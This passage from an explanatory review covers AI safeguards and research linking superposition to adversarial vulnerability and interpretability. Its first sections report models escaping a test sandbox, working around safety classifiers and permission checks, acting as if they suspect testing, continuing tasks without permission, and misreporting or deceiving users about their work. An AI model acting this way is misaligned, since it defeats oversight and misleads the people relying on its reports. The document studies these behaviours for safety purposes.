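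| Filtered pretraining data | The gap in knowledge remains and is harder to fill | Often a new pretraining run |

Classifiers are meant to keep something from the user, so a user with the weights and bad intentions will leave them out. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.1, it would also be publishing Mythos 5.1, and the remaining safeguards would be optional too. CaMeL is also outside the model, but it protects the user from a third party, so someone running an open model on private email has good reason to leave it on.

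One advantage of outer layers is that developers can add them to a hosted model quickly. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 soon after launching it in June 2026. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that access returned by 1 July with a new classifier, which blocks "in over 99% of cases" the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls.

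Trained-in behaviour usually changes with a new version of the model, and it can get worse as well as better. Without outer layers, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.9% of plain harmful requests, and Fable 5.1 did somewhat worse. Mythos improved on a different test, in which Anthropic ran over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to confine an agent), where most tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But compared with earlier Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

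### GPT-6.1 Astra

Outer layers work best when a developer can describe what to block. In September 2026, OpenAI met a problem that was harder to describe. On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, after internal tests, OpenAI had dropped its plan for an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little supervision.

According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to tell users accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The public evidence is OpenAI's own description, without test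 scores, so outsiders can't judge how far the model fell short.

A classifier that looks for weapons or hacking wouldn't catch most of this. Deleting a folder is fine if the user wanted it deleted, but the command alone doesn't show whether they did. A policy like CaMeL's could require permission for certain actions, but somebody would have to list those actions in advance, and it couldn't make the model report its work honestly. Outer layers also depend to some extent on the model not working against them. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked, Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks to finish a user's task.

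Retraining is difficult here because the persistence that gets an agent past a software error can also get it past a limit the user set. Jain told the *Journal* that the balance is hard to find. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression and keep refining the underlying model, which may contribute to later versions of GPT-6.

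## Whether robust models are easier to interpret

Researchers use adversarial training to make image classifiers harder to fool, and it also seems to make them easier to understand. If we calculate how each pixel affects an ordinary classifier's error and display the result as an image, it usually looks like noise. For an adversarially trained classifier, the image tends to show the outline of the object.

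In 2019, Engstrom and colleagues found something similar in networks' representations. They adjusted an unrelated photograph until its representation matched that of a target photograph, as Ilyas and colleagues did to rebuild their training images. The result looked like the target when they used a robust network, but still looked like the starting photograph when they used an ordinary one. Adjusting an image to activate a single neuron of the robust network also tended to produce patterns that people could recognise.

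Part of this follows from the definition of robustness. Changes too small to see can move an ordinary network's representation a long way, so the adjusted photograph may look the same, whereas a robust network's representation moves that far only when the photograph changes visibly. The pictures therefore don't prove that people can follow the robust network's calculation. The result about single neurons is more interesting because it suggests that each neuron in a robust network responds to fewer unrelated things.

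Allen-Zhu and Li's 2020 theory of *feature purification* gives a possible reason. In their account, ordinary training gives a neuron large weights for the feature it mainly detects and tiny weights for many others. The tiny weights hardly matter on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change all those other features at once. Adversarial training removes the tiny weights, which makes the neuron harder to attack and closer to a detector of a single feature. They proved this for a two-layer network on simplified data and illustrated it with experiments on CIFAR-10.

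### Many small pushes

Superposition could explain the same findings. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that attackers exploit the overlap between features that share too few dimensions.

Suppose 20 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, meaning that their directions each have a dot product of 0.1 with the target's. If an attacker increases one of them by 0.1, the reading for the target rises by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. A network can cancel this small error by subtracting 0.05 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. But if the attacker increases all 20 features by 0.1, the reading rises by 0.2, and most of the error gets through. Few of these features occur together in ordinary inputs, so the network rarely needs protection against this.

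The damage depends on what limits the attacker. If each feature can move by up to 0.1, the attacker can also push the target itself, and the overlaps triple the total change from 0.1 to 0.3. If the limit of 0.1 applies instead to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the best attack moves the target by only about 0.11. More crowding strengthens this second attack too. When 100 features fill 20 dimensions evenly, an attacker under the same limit can move a target √5 times (about 2.2 times) as far as without overlap.

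In a deep network, the attacker can repeat this at every layer, because features activated by mistake in one layer become inputs to the next. Gorton and Lewis think this explains why perturbations look like noise, since the features they affect have nothing in common except that they overlap with the target. It could also explain why networks learned about real cats from Ilyas and colleagues' altered images of dogs labelled as cats, if the alterations activated mixtures of features useful for recognising cats.

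The two theories differ on how much a network must give up to become robust. If the tiny weights are only left over from training, a network can lose them with little harm. If they result from storing many features, a network without them has room for fewer. Gorton and Lewis therefore expect an unavoidable trade-off if superposition is the main cause.

### Changing one and measuring the other

Gorton and Lewis tested their idea on small networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, which store more features when the features are rarer. Each network is trained to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then rebuild all 100.

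Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. They then altered the inputs, by up to 10% of their average size, to make the rebuilt features as wrong as possible. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. They do not explain the one exception, a dip in vulnerability at the point where networks store features in pairs of opposite directions.

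This experiment changes superposition only indirectly, by making features rarer, which also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should make a network look more robust, because an attacker has fewer active outputs to influence. If so, the true effect of superposition is larger than they measured.

They also tested the opposite direction by training networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. When features were equally rare, these networks had less superposition and were less vulnerable than ordinary ones. In one pair they compared closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the robust one. But the robust networks were often harder to fool than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

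Because nobody can count the features in a real network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier. They used the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as a proxy for superposition. They trained SAEs on an ordinary ResNet18 and on versions trained against increasingly large changes to the input images. With the same number of active entries, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis reason that crowded features are harder to reconstruct, and say they can't think of anything else that would lower the error.

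Another possibility is that the activations stay close to a few dimensions, which would make them easier to rebuild whatever they encode. Squeezing the same features into fewer dimensions would also make them overlap more, so SAE error could fall while superposition rises. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, SAEs could rebuild activations fairly well without finding most of the features, which is another reason not to rely much on the error.

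Another result fits the theory better. A strong attack raised the average number of active SAE entries in ResNet18's last stage from 126 to 351, as we would expect if it worked by pushing many features at once. A weaker, one-step attack raised it only to 128. Some of the extra entries may arise because the SAE has difficulty with unfamiliar activations. Comparing the attacks with random noise of the same size would help to settle this.

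### Attacks that follow the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, control overlap more directly. In their task, each input holds pieces of evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. The network must pass this evidence through a narrow layer. Because the right answer depends only on these totals, the researchers can recompute it after an attack. They count an attack as successful only if the network's answer changes and the right answer stays the same.

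When the layer had one dimension per class, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. With two dimensions, robust accuracy was 75.8% for four classes and 11.1% for eight. The number of classes can't explain all of this drop, because a network with ten classes and five dimensions had a robust accuracy of 87.2%.

The overlaps also predict what an attack will look like. The best change to input i for switching the network's classification from j to k is proportional to vᵢ·(w_k − w_j), where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores input i, and w_j and w_k are the directions it uses to read the two classes.

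Suppose classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. The direction from class 1 to class 2 is (−1, 1). If class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2, its dot product with (−1, 1) is zero, so the attacker doesn't change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 points along (1, −1)/√2, the dot product is −√2, so the attacker also reduces the evidence for class 3. The overlaps are the same size in both networks, but the best attacks differ.

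Attacks found by PGD matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. A close match was to be expected, because the main test network is linear and so the gradient that PGD follows is nearly the same as the formula.

In the transfer experiments, separately trained networks arranged the classes in nearly the same way when neighbouring classes tended to have evidence at the same time, and 98% of attacks on one network also worked on another. When the evidence for each class was independent, the arrangements varied and only 5% of attacks transferred. Ilyas and colleagues attributed transfer to faint patterns that networks learn in common. Stevinson and colleagues add that it depends on how each network arranges what it has learned.

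They then put a narrow layer just before the readout of image classifiers. In one case, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between those classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on classes not directly involved in the attack was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Overlap can also arise without a narrow layer. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions that one network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

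But widening the layer hardly made the classifiers more robust. Going from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between classes from 0.61 to 0.12, yet accuracy under attack, with changes of up to 2 per colour value, rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the share of correctly classified images that were still classified correctly under attack fell from about 20% to 15%.

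Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability doesn't come from a lack of capacity. The figures also suggest that it doesn't come mainly from overlap in the last layer. It could still come from superposition in earlier layers, which is much harder to measure. The researchers claim only that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, and accept that there are other causes.

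### Dropping the features an attacker can swamp

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network discard its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent.

Elimadi tested this on the same kind of network, with 100 features and 20 dimensions. He gave 30 features a strength of up to 6 and the other 70 a strength of up to 0.2, and treated the weak ones as non-robust. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four levels of rarity he tried. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels.

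The design makes this result hard to avoid. When each feature is present 20% of the time, a typical input has a size of about 13, nearly all of it from the strong features. The attacker may change the input by a tenth of that, or about 1.3, which is more than six times the greatest strength of a weak feature. Weak features are therefore of little use to a network trained against this attacker. Elimadi also chose levels of rarity at which adversarial training consistently dropped more features than ordinary training, so the results don't show how general the effect is.

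He acknowledges that his weak features only roughly match the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, because their definition depends on labels and his networks have none.

The last step of his account, that fewer features mean less superposition, is true by definition. He measures superposition by adding up the squared lengths of all the feature directions and dividing by the number of dimensions, so dropping features lowers it. The remaining 30 features still have to share 20 dimensions.

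If the same thing happens in real networks, a robust network may be easier to interpret partly because it has learned to detect less. That would fit the loss of clean accuracy that usually comes with adversarial training.

### Which links are causal

Most of the experiments on toy networks support causal claims because the researchers change one thing and measure its effect on another, but the evidence from image classifiers is incomplete.

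| Proposed link | Toy networks | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| More superposition makes a network easier to fool | Causal, since researchers varied rarity, classes and dimensions | Not shown, since reducing overlap in the last layer barely helped |
| Adversarial training reduces superposition | Causal | Causal for SAE error, which may not track superposition |
| Attacks exploit the overlaps | Causal, since attacks failed when the overlaps were gone | Correlational |
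| Adversarial training drops non-robust features, which reduces crowding | Causal for the dropping, true by definition for the crowding | Not tested |

The most useful experiment still to be done is to reduce superposition throughout a real network and then attack that network. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do this. Weight-sparse training might work for small language models, because it makes superposition harder. But a sparse model can still be easy to fool, as the circuit that miscounted brackets showed.

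### Whether interpretable models resist attack

If robust networks are easier to interpret, interpretable networks might also be more robust. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) tests this on models that rate the emotions in film music. The interpretable model is a concept bottleneck, which first predicts seven qualities that musicians had rated, such as dissonance and rhythmic complexity, and then combines them in a linear layer to predict eight ratings, such as fear, tenderness and tension.

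The researchers compared the bottleneck model with two opaque models. One predicted the emotions directly. The other had the same narrow layer as the bottleneck model but was not trained on the seven qualities, which separates the effect of the concepts from the effect of the architecture. The researchers also adversarially trained a version of each opaque model. They trained every model ten times and then altered the test clips to make the predictions as wrong as possible.

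The attack increased the interpretable model's errors much less than those of either opaque model, and about as much as those of the adversarially trained models. On unaltered music, the interpretable model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.73 for the direct opaque model and 0.67 for its adversarially trained version. Using concepts therefore gave similar robustness to adversarial training, with a similar loss of accuracy, but without the computation needed to generate attacks during training.

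This is a promising result, but it has several weaknesses:

- The adversarial training was mild. The models trained on attacked music only in every fifth epoch, so they were not a demanding standard to match.
- The interpretable model learned from the musicians' ratings, which the opaque models never saw. The extra information may have made it more robust, whether or not people could understand it.
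- The attack was crude. Each step was twice as large as the permitted change, so every step pushed the values to one limit or the other. A finer attack might do more damage, and might change the ranking.
- The test set contained only about 36 clips.

Hoedt and colleagues stress that they studied only one interpretable model and one task. In preliminary experiments, adversarial training made the concept model even more robust, but the model also lost more accuracy on unaltered music. The concepts evidently hadn't removed all the weaknesses that adversarial training can correct.

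Concepts could plausibly help, because a model that must predict dissonance as people hear it is less free to rely on patterns that people can't hear. But as with the bird attributes, it could still predict dissonance from a brittle cue.

The evidence on prototype networks is much less encouraging. "Birds look like cars" showed that their prototypes can be replaced with car parts and that their explanations can hide a backdoor. Baniecki and Biecek also describe earlier work by Hoffmann and colleagues, who broke ProtoPNet with a simple adversarial example. They cite other researchers who found that adversarial training made prototype networks for text more robust, and who proposed it as a defence for concept bottlenecks. This suggests that an interpretable structure is not enough to make a network robust.

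These findings are compatible with the music study, because the models differ in what ties their parts to human judgement. Musicians' ratings guided each concept in the music model. A prototype only has to match patches that the network itself represents as similar, and an attacker can exploit that representation. The attackers who swapped prototypes or planted backdoors could also alter the model, whereas Hoedt and colleagues' attacker could alter only the music.

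Training a network to have readable gradients may also make it more robust. Hoedt and colleagues cite studies in which penalizing gradients or using saliency maps to guide training made networks more robust. These methods shape how the output responds to small changes in the input, and attackers exploit that same response. Their success therefore doesn't imply that every kind of interpretability would make networks more robust.

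### Beyond images

Most of the evidence that robust networks are easier to interpret comes from photographs, where attackers are usually limited to changes that people mostly can't see. A network trained to ignore such changes has to rely more on things that people can see, so we would expect its features to look more meaningful.

Text has no obvious equivalent to a small change in an image's pixels. Changing one word in a sentence can preserve its meaning or reverse it, so a limit of one word per sentence would include changes that should affect the model's output. In a table of medical measurements, the same small change may be trivial in one column and a sign of disease in another. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore whatever changes its designer allows, so its features should match human judgement only as well as those changes do.

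Cresswell similarly writes that robust features don't match patterns people can perceive in other kinds of data as they do in images, and that adversarial training can then make a model's behaviour harder to explain and its explanations less faithful. His support for this mismatch is thin, consisting of one paper on fooling reading-comprehension systems and another on fooling speech recognition. Such attacks can show that these systems rely on brittle cues, but not whether more robust versions would be harder to interpret.

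The music study is a partial exception, since it linked its concepts to robustness in audio. But it tested whether an interpretable model was robust, not whether adversarial training had made the opaque models easier to interpret. The altered clips may also have sounded different to listeners. The added noise was about 32 to 37 decibels quieter than the music, and earlier work had found even quieter changes, at about 40 decibels below the original sound, moderately perceptible.
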